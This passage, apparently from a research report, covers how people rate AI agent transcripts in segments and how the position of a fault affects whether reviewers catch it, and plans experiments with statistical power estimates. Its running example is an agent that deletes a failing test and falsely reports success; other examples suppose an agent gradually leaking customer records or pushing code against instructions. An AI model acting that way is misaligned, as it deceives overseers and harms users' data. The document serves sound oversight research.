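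In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), model judges flagged individual steps that seemed wrong, and three experienced data scientists then checked the flags. They rejected 287 of 1,131 flags (25%). On 15 runs that all three checked, their agreement was about 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But they didn't look for errors in steps the models had passed, so the dataset cannot show how many errors the models missed.

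None of these projects moved the same fault to a different position, so their agreement figures don't measure order effects. In OSWorld-Pro, each subgoal label depends on the step before, so the annotator and the reviewer both had to work through the run in order and could share the same bias.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a transcript has 20 segments, and readers score 19 of them 9 out of 10 and one of them 1. Then

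mean = (19 × 9 + 1) / 20 = 8.6

minimum = 1

Neither result depends on where the bad segment comes, so the rule itself cannot create an order effect. It also can't remove one already in the scores: if a good opening leads a reader to give a late fault 4 instead of 1, the minimum rises to 4.

The mean can also hide a serious fault behind high scores for other segments, especially in a long transcript. The minimum avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish one fault from ten, and it depends entirely on the harshest score. If scores for sound segments vary around 9 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 20 will average about 7.1 and the lowest of 40 about 6.8. Longer transcripts would score lower even if the agent did nothing wrong.

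For achievements, a team can use the opposite rule and count one as done if any segment shows it. Wang and colleagues do this for subgoals. Jang and colleagues tried it with a model judge that was given each step separately, and the judge was too lenient. It marked 188 criteria as met that people considered unmet, about half of all the unmet criteria. A judge given the whole run made this mistake on 79.

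Small errors at each step can add up to a result like this. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly crediting a criterion at each of 34 steps, roughly the average length of this agent's runs, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.98³⁴ = 0.50

No single number suits every purpose, so a team could report the mean segment rating as a measure of ordinary quality and list the worst segment separately for safety. That way, readers would still see one bad segment among 19 good ones.

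### How false alarms add up

If one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole transcript, a low error rate per segment can still produce many false alarms. Suppose that a reader wrongly flags 5% of clean segments and that these errors are independent. The chance that a clean 20-segment transcript gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A team could count a segment as faulty only if two readers flag it. Both would wrongly flag a given clean segment only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, which cuts the false-flag rate for the whole transcript to about 5%. But if each reader catches 80% of faulty segments, both catch only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The table compares this rule with others.

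| Who must flag the segment | Clean transcripts with a false alarm | Faulty segments caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 64% | 80% |
| Both of two readers | 5% | 64% |
| Either of two readers | 87% | 96% |
| At least two of three readers | 14% | 90% |

A majority vote of three readers catches more faults than a single reader and produces far fewer false alarms, but it triples the reading. The gain with real readers will also be smaller than in the table, because they tend to find the same segments confusing. If two readers always made the same mistakes, requiring both to agree would give the same results as using one reader.

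Sending only flagged segments to a second reader would take less work. In a clean transcript, that is one segment in 20 on average. But a reader who knows a segment has already been flagged is no longer independent. Mixing in some unflagged segments, without saying which is which, would help with this and let the team check what the first reader missed.

### Harm that no single segment shows

Some misconduct is visible only to a reader who connects several segments. In the running example, someone who reads only the tenth segment sees the remaining tests pass and a report that the agent has converted every test, with no sign that the report is false. Someone who reads only the ninth segment sees the deletion but not the false report that conceals it.

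Harm can also build up gradually. Suppose an agent copies a few customer records to an outside server in each of 20 segments. Someone rating one segment at a time might take each transfer for routine work and miss that together they leak the whole database. One remedy is to have someone compare the segments afterwards, using a list of every file the agent changed, every transfer it made and every claim in its report.

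A step can also look innocent when the rater hasn't seen the earlier steps. Pushing code to a shared repository is normal unless the user said at step 1 not to do it. People rating segments therefore need the original instructions and any later changes to them. They may also need to know what happens next. Pisupati and colleagues describe a model judge that couldn't see later steps and flagged a reasonable intermediate step too soon.

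Segmenting a transcript helps less when readers see more of the history, because their first impression can then influence them more. If the reader of the ninth segment has to read the first 32 steps to understand it, segmenting does little to keep the good opening from affecting how they rate the deletion.

Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when designing their model judge. They first asked it about each step and subgoal separately, which took many calls and ignored the order of the subgoals. They then gave the model its earlier answers, and finally the whole run at once. The final design gives the judge all the context but also lets early steps affect how it judges later ones.

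A compromise is to give readers the facts, such as the instructions, the commands the agent ran and the current state of the files, without the agent's commentary. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method called linear sequential unmasking, in which forensic experts examine the evidence before they see background information that might bias them. A segment reader could likewise judge a deletion before reading the agent's reasoning about it. Readers would still need to see that reasoning afterwards, since it may contain a good explanation or an admission.

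### Do interim ratings change the final one?

A reader who scores each segment in order before rating the whole transcript is responding step by step. The belief-adjustment model predicts that this will cause recency, at least in a short series. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes a 1998 study by Kerstholt and Jackson that fits this prediction. People who judged a defendant's guilt after each piece of evidence showed recency, while those who judged guilt only at the end showed it only if they had received background information.

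Interim ratings might instead make readers feel committed to their early opinion. In a 1969 study by Stone, mock jurors gave tentative verdicts partway through a case, and the side presented first had an advantage. According to Otgaar and colleagues, jurors' final verdicts also tended to match their tentative ones. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes similar experiments by Carlson and Russo with 248 students. The students' early leanings biased how they viewed new evidence, even though a video had asked them not to reach hasty conclusions.

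People can form a leaning without telling anyone, so these findings do not establish that stating an opinion causes the bias. In their second experiment, Engel and colleagues tested whether it does. They had 332 people read evidence about a theft, and asked about half of them at the halfway point which verdict they leaned towards. The table shows the average final estimates of the probability of guilt for the two most one-sided orders.

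| | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of innocence first | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim verdict | 54.0% | 68.7% | 14.7 points |
| Interim verdict | 53.3% | 64.1% | 10.8 points |

Both groups showed recency. The effect was 3.9 points smaller among those who gave an interim verdict, which is consistent with commitment, but the difference was not significant. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 18 points less recency to 10 points more, so a moderate commitment effect is still possible.

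The same experiment shows why matching verdicts are poor evidence of commitment. People who leaned towards guilt halfway gave final estimates about 24 points higher than those who leaned towards innocence, after adjustment for the order of evidence. Commitment could explain this difference, but some people may instead have found the evidence of guilt more convincing throughout. This could also explain why Stone's jurors stuck to their tentative verdicts.

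Other studies do not settle whether rating in segments helps. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* reports that people can change their beliefs less when asked for interim judgments. In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (2012), mock jurors read news stories about a case before judging it. The latest stories had more influence on which side they thought was ahead as they read, but the earliest had more influence on their verdicts. Segment scores and final ratings of a transcript might therefore show opposite order effects.

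These jurors were all forming one overall opinion about guilt, whereas a segment rater answers a new question about each part. The results therefore apply more directly to the reader's final rating than to their segment scores. Engel and colleagues also collected jurors' leanings anonymously and told them these were not binding. Teams could do the same by keeping interim scores private and letting readers revise them. Otgaar and colleagues recommend that experts record whether each new piece of evidence changed their conclusion. A similar record from readers would show a team where their opinions changed.

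### Who should rate the segments?

A team can give all the segments to one reader or give each segment to a different reader. It can also have someone who sees the segment scores rate the whole transcript at the end.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for all segments | The reader knows the history | Early segments influence later scores |
| A different reader for each segment | A good opening has less influence | Nobody connects the segments |
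| Final rating with segment scores in view | Someone can connect and weigh the faults | The scores may become anchors |

A single reader is the cheapest option and should notice that the closing report contradicts step 36, if they remember the deletion. Answering the same question about every segment may also keep them alert, as responding to every image may have done in Pesenti and colleagues' experiments.

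If a different reader rates each segment, the total reading depends on how much context each reader gets. In the running example, ten readers who each see only their own segment read ten segments in total. If each also reads the previous segment, the total is 19. If each reads everything up to and including their own segment, the total is 55, and the reader of the ninth segment again reads the whole good opening. Differences between readers can also look like an order effect if, for example, the strictest readers get the last segments, so the team should assign segments at random.

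Detailed labels can take a lot of time even with one main reader. Labeling nearly 17,000 steps for OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 18 minutes per step including the reviewers' work. Most reviews would need fewer questions and longer segments.

A final rater who sees the segment scores is unlikely to miss a fault that someone has already marked, but may still discount it. An average of 8.6 at the top of the page could anchor the rater and make discounting more likely. It would be better to show the rater the lowest scores with the reasons for them, and leave out the average. The team could also cap the overall rating when a second reader confirms a severe fault, and require a written explanation for any exception.

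For a run that might be a serious incident, the most promising arrangement is to have different readers score the segments and a new reader judge the whole. The segment readers have less chance to form a first impression, and the final reader can look for harm that crosses segments. For routine reviews, one reader could answer a few factual questions after each segment, with the worst segment always reported separately. The reader would then have to examine the ninth file, and the deletion would not be hidden in an average with eight good files, but the reader's first impression could still affect the scores.

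## How can order be randomised, and how would the effect be measured?

In most experiments on order effects, researchers shuffle the material. But shuffling the steps of a transcript would usually produce nonsense, because the steps depend on one another. In the running example, the agent can't delete a failing test before running it, and the error message at one step explains the edit at the next. Researchers therefore have to find parts of the run or the rating process that they can reorder without changing what the agent did.

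### What can be reordered

| What to randomise | Bias it counters | Cost in comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Order of independent subtasks in a run | The same subtask always coming first or last | Small, if the subtasks really are independent |
| Segment a reader opens first | First impressions always coming from the opening | Readers see actions before the reasons for them |
| Which reader gets which segment | One reader's impression spreading over the whole run | Nobody follows the whole run |
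| Queue of transcripts | Carry-over and drifting standards | None within a transcript |
| Left or right placement of two runs | A preference for one side of the screen | None from the placement, but readers must keep two runs in mind |

None of these methods makes any single reader less biased, but they let the bias average out over many readers.

Reordering subtasks keeps the run readable, but few tasks allow it. The agent in the running example can convert nine separate test files in any order, whereas an agent fixing a bug has to find the fault before it can edit the code.

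Classroom research offers some evidence on the order of segments. In *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*, Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014) had eight trained raters score videos of 141 school lessons, each 40 minutes long. Two raters scored whole lessons, two scored the halves in order, two scored the halves in random order, mixed with other teachers' lessons, and two scored ten-minute quarters in order.

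Scores for the two halves of a lesson correlated at 0.64 to 0.76 when raters saw them in order, but at 0.40 to 0.48 when the order was random. Mashburn and colleagues conclude that raters who continue straight to the second half rarely change their minds. Raters' standards may also have shifted over time, which could explain some of the drop, because raters in the random arrangement could score the two halves weeks apart. Estimated reliability was highest with random halves and lowest with ten-minute quarters, perhaps because ten minutes was too short to show a complete exchange between teacher and pupils. But with only two raters per arrangement, these differences could reflect who the raters were.

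Jentsch, Senden and colleagues (2025), in *Using Generalizability Theory to examine the effects of presentation order*, compared two ways of assigning raters to 30 lessons. For each lesson, one rater scored both halves in order and two others scored one half each, with four raters rotating through these roles. Average scores hardly differed between the two arrangements, but differences between lessons made up 41–57% of the variation in the sequential scores, compared with 10–18% in the others. One person gave both sequential scores for a lesson, so that person's overall impression of it would look like a real difference between lessons. Comparing only average scores would not reveal this.

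Splitting up the material can also hide faults. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators which of two English translations of a Chinese news text, one human and one machine, was more accurate. Leaving out ties, the translators chose the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons of single sentences shown in random order, and in 104 of 178 comparisons of whole articles. In one article, the machine had translated the name of an app in three different ways, an inconsistency that raters could not see in a single sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes the same problem with the name of a festival. Raters who see the steps of a transcript separately could likewise fail to connect the deleted test with the misleading report at step 40.

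Readers with too little context may also be too lenient. In *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), crowd workers judged film recommendations from 40 conversations. Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation called recommendations relevant more often and agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.70 for those who saw all of it). Workers who saw only the user's first request gave ratings much like those from the full conversation. Giving every segment reader the original instructions therefore seems an easy safeguard, although it would not help them notice a contradiction between two distant steps.

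Shuffling the queue does not help if a rater's opinion of an agent lasts from one session to the next. In that case, Pesenti and colleagues recommend using different people for each session, so that someone who rated last month's version of an agent would not rate the new one.

Evaluators already randomise placement in paired comparisons. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared 40 pairs of automatically written evaluations of agents without knowing which system had written which, and the presentation order was random. If raters compare two agents' runs this way and tend to favour the one on the left, each agent benefits equally often. But randomising placement doesn't remove order effects within a run, because a rater who forgives late faults will forgive them in both runs.

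### A precedent from code review

The closest existing experiment varied the position of bugs in a code review. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a change to five files. The researchers had planted one bug in the first file and another in the last without telling the developers, and they swapped the two files for about half of them. The two files were similar in length and did not depend on each other. The researchers renamed them so that the list stayed in alphabetical order, as developers would expect.

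| Planted bug | Found when first | Found when last | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition that left out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered only for the first bug because finding it took more effort. Readers had to compare the code with its documentation, whereas the second bug was a missing "break" command, which many programmers look for out of habit. But the data are too imprecise to show that position affected the two bugs differently. The 95% confidence interval for the second bug runs from about 10 points in favour of the last position to 28 points in favour of the first, so the effect could have been just as large as for the first bug.

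Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which is consistent with fading attention. Yet when asked afterwards, 73% of them said the position of the first bug had not affected whether they found it. Asking transcript raters whether order influenced them is therefore unlikely to be a good test.

The developers did not rate the change overall, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have discounted a late bug. Unlike people rating an agent's transcript, they also had no written reasoning from the author that could excuse a fault.

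### Placing the same fault early, in the middle or late

An experiment on transcripts could start from runs made up of independent subtasks. For the running example, the researchers would make four versions:

- early: the agent converts the affected file first and deletes the test at step 4
- middle: it converts that file fifth and deletes the test at step 20
- late: it converts that file last and deletes the test at step 36
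- clean: it repairs the failing test, so its closing report is true

The fault is the same in the first three versions because the whole four-step segment, including the agent's reasoning, moves. The researchers would have to remove phrases such as "as in the previous file" and correct the timestamps. They could then ask pilot readers whether any version seems edited.

The researchers might prepare ten or more base runs with different faults, such as hiding a failed check or copying a file without permission. The two bugs in the code review suggest that one run with one kind of fault would not be enough.

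Later steps can reveal an early fault, making it easier to find for reasons unrelated to the reader's memory or first impression. If the agent runs the full test suite after each file, deleting a test early leaves eight later outputs that show one test too few, while deleting it late leaves none before the final check. To prevent this, the agent should test only the current file until the last four steps, and no later step should mention or repair the deletion.

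The researchers could also add such clues deliberately to study their effect. In an extra pair of versions, one with an early deletion and one with a late deletion, a tool output at step 38 would list the test as missing. If the score gap was smaller than in the original pair, much of the original gap probably came from readers missing the fault. In another pair, the agent would restore the test at step 38. The rating rule determines whether this repair should raise the score, so the researchers would have to settle that in advance.

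Half of the raters would rate the whole transcript once. The other half would rate each segment and then the whole transcript, so that both groups give a comparable final score. If the segment raters answer "Did the agent do anything it should not have done?" ten times, the other group should at least see the question before they start reading. Otherwise, any improvement might come from being prompted to look for misconduct and not from rating in segments.

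After reading, each rater would do four things in this order:

1. Rate the run from 0 to 100.
2. List any faults and the steps where they occurred.
3. Rate the severity of each fault they listed.
4. Look at the planted fault, whether or not they found it, and give a revised overall rating.

Raters would give the overall rating first because listing faults could change it. Two people who don't know the purpose of the study would decide whether each description matches the planted fault. Any fault reported in a clean run is probably a false alarm. Counting these false alarms would let the researchers separate poor detection from reluctance to report, using the signal detection measures described earlier.

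### Telling missed faults from discounted ones

Suppose clean runs average 88 points, runs with an early fault 74 and runs with a late fault 80. The late fault costs the agent 8 points instead of 14, which is an order effect of +6. At least two patterns could produce it:

| Pattern | Drop for the early fault | Drop for the late fault |
|---|---|---|
| More readers miss the late fault | 70% notice × 20 points = 14 | 40% notice × 20 points = 8 |
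| Readers discount the late fault | 70% notice × 20 points = 14 | 70% notice × 11.4 points = 8 |

The raters' lists of faults show what percentage of them noticed each fault. The size of the deduction is harder to compare fairly, because raters who notice a late fault may be unusually careful or strict. If only strict raters notice it, they may take off 20 points where an average rater would have taken off 10, which would hide any tendency to penalise late faults less.

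The revised ratings avoid this problem because every reader gives one. If the late version still scores higher after all readers have seen the deletion, readers are discounting the deletion when it comes late. If the gap disappears, they had probably missed it the first time. Pointing out a fault may make it seem more serious, so the revised ratings are useful mainly for comparing positions.

Even a clear order effect could have a cause other than the good opening, so the researchers would also need late-fault versions with an equally long opening that is faultless but dull.

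### Counterbalancing with a Latin square

Nobody should read two versions of the same run, because they would recognise it. But if every rater saw run A with an early fault and run B with a late one, the researchers could not tell whether a difference came from the position or from the runs. Counterbalancing solves this by rotating the positions among groups of raters:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
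|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Early | Middle | Late |
| Group 2 | Middle | Late | Early |
| Group 3 | Late | Early | Middle |

This is a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. Every group rates a run in each position, and every run appears in each position, so easy runs and strict groups affect the averages for all three positions equally.

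The square does not fully balance carry-over. If everyone reads A, then B, then C, an early fault either comes first or follows a late one, but never follows a middle one. Adding three more groups with the rows reversed (the first becomes late, middle, early) makes every position follow every other equally often. The researchers could also give each rater a random queue, with clean runs mixed in.

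### The regression

A regression can estimate the effect of position while allowing for differences between raters and between runs. For whether a rater reports the planted fault, it could be

logit(pᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁Mᵢⱼ + β₂Lᵢⱼ + β₃Sᵢ + β₄MᵢⱼSᵢ + β₅LᵢⱼSᵢ + β₆Qᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that rater i reports the fault in run j, and the logit is again the logarithm of the odds.

| Term | Meaning |
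|---|---|
| β₀ | Starting point: an early fault, a whole-transcript rating and the first transcript in the queue |
| β₁M and β₂L | Change when the fault is in the middle (M = 1) or late (L = 1) |
| β₃S | Effect of segment-level rating (S = 1) on finding an early fault |
| β₄MS and β₅LS | How much segment-level rating changes the effect of a middle or late position |
| β₆Q | Drift with each transcript already read (Q) |
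| uᵢ | How much more or less often rater i reports faults than the average rater |
| vⱼ | How much easier or harder the fault in run j is to find than average |

If 70% of readers find the early fault and 55% find the late one, β₂ is about −0.65. A positive β₅ would then mean that segment-level rating narrows the gap.

The model for the overall rating has the rating itself in place of the logit, and the same right-hand side plus an error term. D, the order effect defined at the beginning, is then β₂ for readers who give whole-transcript ratings and β₂ + β₅ for segment raters. D is also the bias, because the three faulty versions should get the same score.

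The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are called random intercepts. Pesenti and colleagues used them for participants and images, and *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) used them for annotators and dialogues. Researchers include both because they want to draw conclusions about raters and runs beyond those in the study. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) make the same point about psychology experiments in general.

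Position may also matter more for some raters or faults than for others. The researchers can allow for this with random slopes, which let the effect of a late position vary. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, notes that adding slopes tends to produce fewer false positives but may cause researchers to miss real effects. Including slopes seems right here, because the effect of position may have differed between the two bugs in the code review.

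### How many ratings would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a drop from 70% of readers finding an early fault to 55% finding a late one. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) with a test at the 5% level. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that, for independent ratings, becomes

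m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 160 ratings per condition

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power.

Ratings by the same person are not independent, since a careful reader will find more faults in every transcript. Let ρ be the correlation between one rater's results and n the number of faulty transcripts each rater reads. If each rater sees the fault in only one position, Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample by the design effect:

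1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This raises the number of ratings needed to 160 × 1.9 = 304 per condition, or 608 for two conditions. If each rater rates ten transcripts, that takes 61 raters, or 62 for equal groups. At 14 minutes per transcript, the ratings would take about 142 hours in total, excluding the clean runs.

If each rater instead sees five early and five late faults, the correlation makes the comparison more precise. A strict rater is strict in both conditions, so the strictness cancels out when the researchers compare the two conditions. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show that the multiplier is then about 1 − ρ, or 0.9 here. They derived this for numerical outcomes, so it is only approximate for a yes-or-no result.

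| Design | Ratings per condition | Raters for two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty transcript per rater | 160 | 320 |
| Ten per rater, fault always in the same position | 304 | 61 |
| Ten per rater, five early and five late | 144 | 29 |

In the second design, raters who find several faults in the last segment will learn to look there. The third avoids this, but raters may become suspicious after the first fault and check everything more carefully. The first is closest to ordinary reviewing but needs by far the most raters. A reasonable compromise is to use the third design with many clean runs, then check whether the result looks similar when counting only each rater's first faulty transcript.

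Faults would have to be more common in the experiment than in ordinary work, because making them as rare would cost too much. If only 2% of the transcripts contained a fault, getting 608 readings of faulty transcripts would take 30,400 readings in total. The experiment would therefore probably overstate how often raters detect faults in ordinary work, even if its comparison between positions were sound.

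The correlation of 0.1 is a guess that a pilot study should replace. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* gives a way to get it from the regression, where σ² is the variance of uᵢ:

ρ = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a σ² of about 0.37. If a typical rater then finds 55% of late faults, one who is a standard deviation better would find about 69%. This correlation is on the logit scale, so using it in the design effect is an approximation.

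Testing whether segment-level rating reduces the order effect takes more data than testing for the effect alone. If segment-level rating removed the 15-point gap, the researchers would need about 307 ratings in each of four conditions (early or late, whole or segment) before adjusting for repeated ratings. If it only halved the gap, they would need about 1,259 in each. A small study that finds no benefit from segments would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

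The code review experiment was too small. Fregnan and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 92 participants to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, such as 60% against 50%, but the formula above gives 385 per group for that difference. With about 53 people per group, they had only about a 37% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 55%.

The power to detect an order effect depends on the number of raters and the number of runs, as well as the total number of ratings. In simulations for *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), power fell sharply when the same number of judgments came from only a few raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a common design in language research, three raters scoring 100 items, can reliably detect only large differences (about 20 points or more on a 100-point scale).

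More raters can't make up for too few runs. Suppose the effect of a late position varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three runs, the average effect has a standard error of at least 10/√3 = 5.8 points, however many people rate them. That is too large to detect a 15-point effect with 80% power, which requires a standard error of about 5.4 or less. With ten runs the minimum falls to 3.2, so the standard error can stay below 5.4 even after variation between ratings is added.

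The figure of 304 is a minimum because it leaves out variation between runs, which a simulation can include. Pesenti and colleagues simulated their experiment in advance and found that 330 people judging 40 images each would give 82% power to detect a small-to-medium effect. A team planning a transcript experiment could do the same with estimates from a pilot.

### What existing rating logs can show

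Organisations that already have thousands of ratings could look for an order effect in them without running an experiment. Before their experiment, Fregnan and colleagues looked for one in the review comments on 219,476 proposed code changes from 138 projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Their model implies that the odds of receiving any comment were roughly a quarter lower for the last file than for the first.

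The files were listed alphabetically, so a file's position depended on its name. Test files tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments wherever they appear. The researchers could adjust for this known difference, but early and late files may differ in other ways. The number of comments also doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers missed.

These problems are worse for transcripts because agents do different things late in a run. A closing report has no equivalent at step 4, so no adjustment can make that comparison possible. An early fault can also change everything the agent does afterwards. If raters flag fewer faults near the end, the agents may have made fewer mistakes there, or the raters may have missed more. A careful second reading of a random sample would help establish how many faults the first raters missed at each stage, but early and late faults would still differ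 in kind.

Logs are more useful for studying the effects of queue order. A team that assigned transcripts in random order and recorded that order can estimate drift and carry-over directly. Without random assignment, a run of low scores might occur only because someone uploaded all the failures together.

If several people have already rated the same transcripts, a team can use those ratings to estimate how much raters and runs differ, and put the estimates into the simulation it uses to plan the study. Records of which steps people opened, and for how long, can show whether they reached the end of a transcript, but not whether they understood what they saw.
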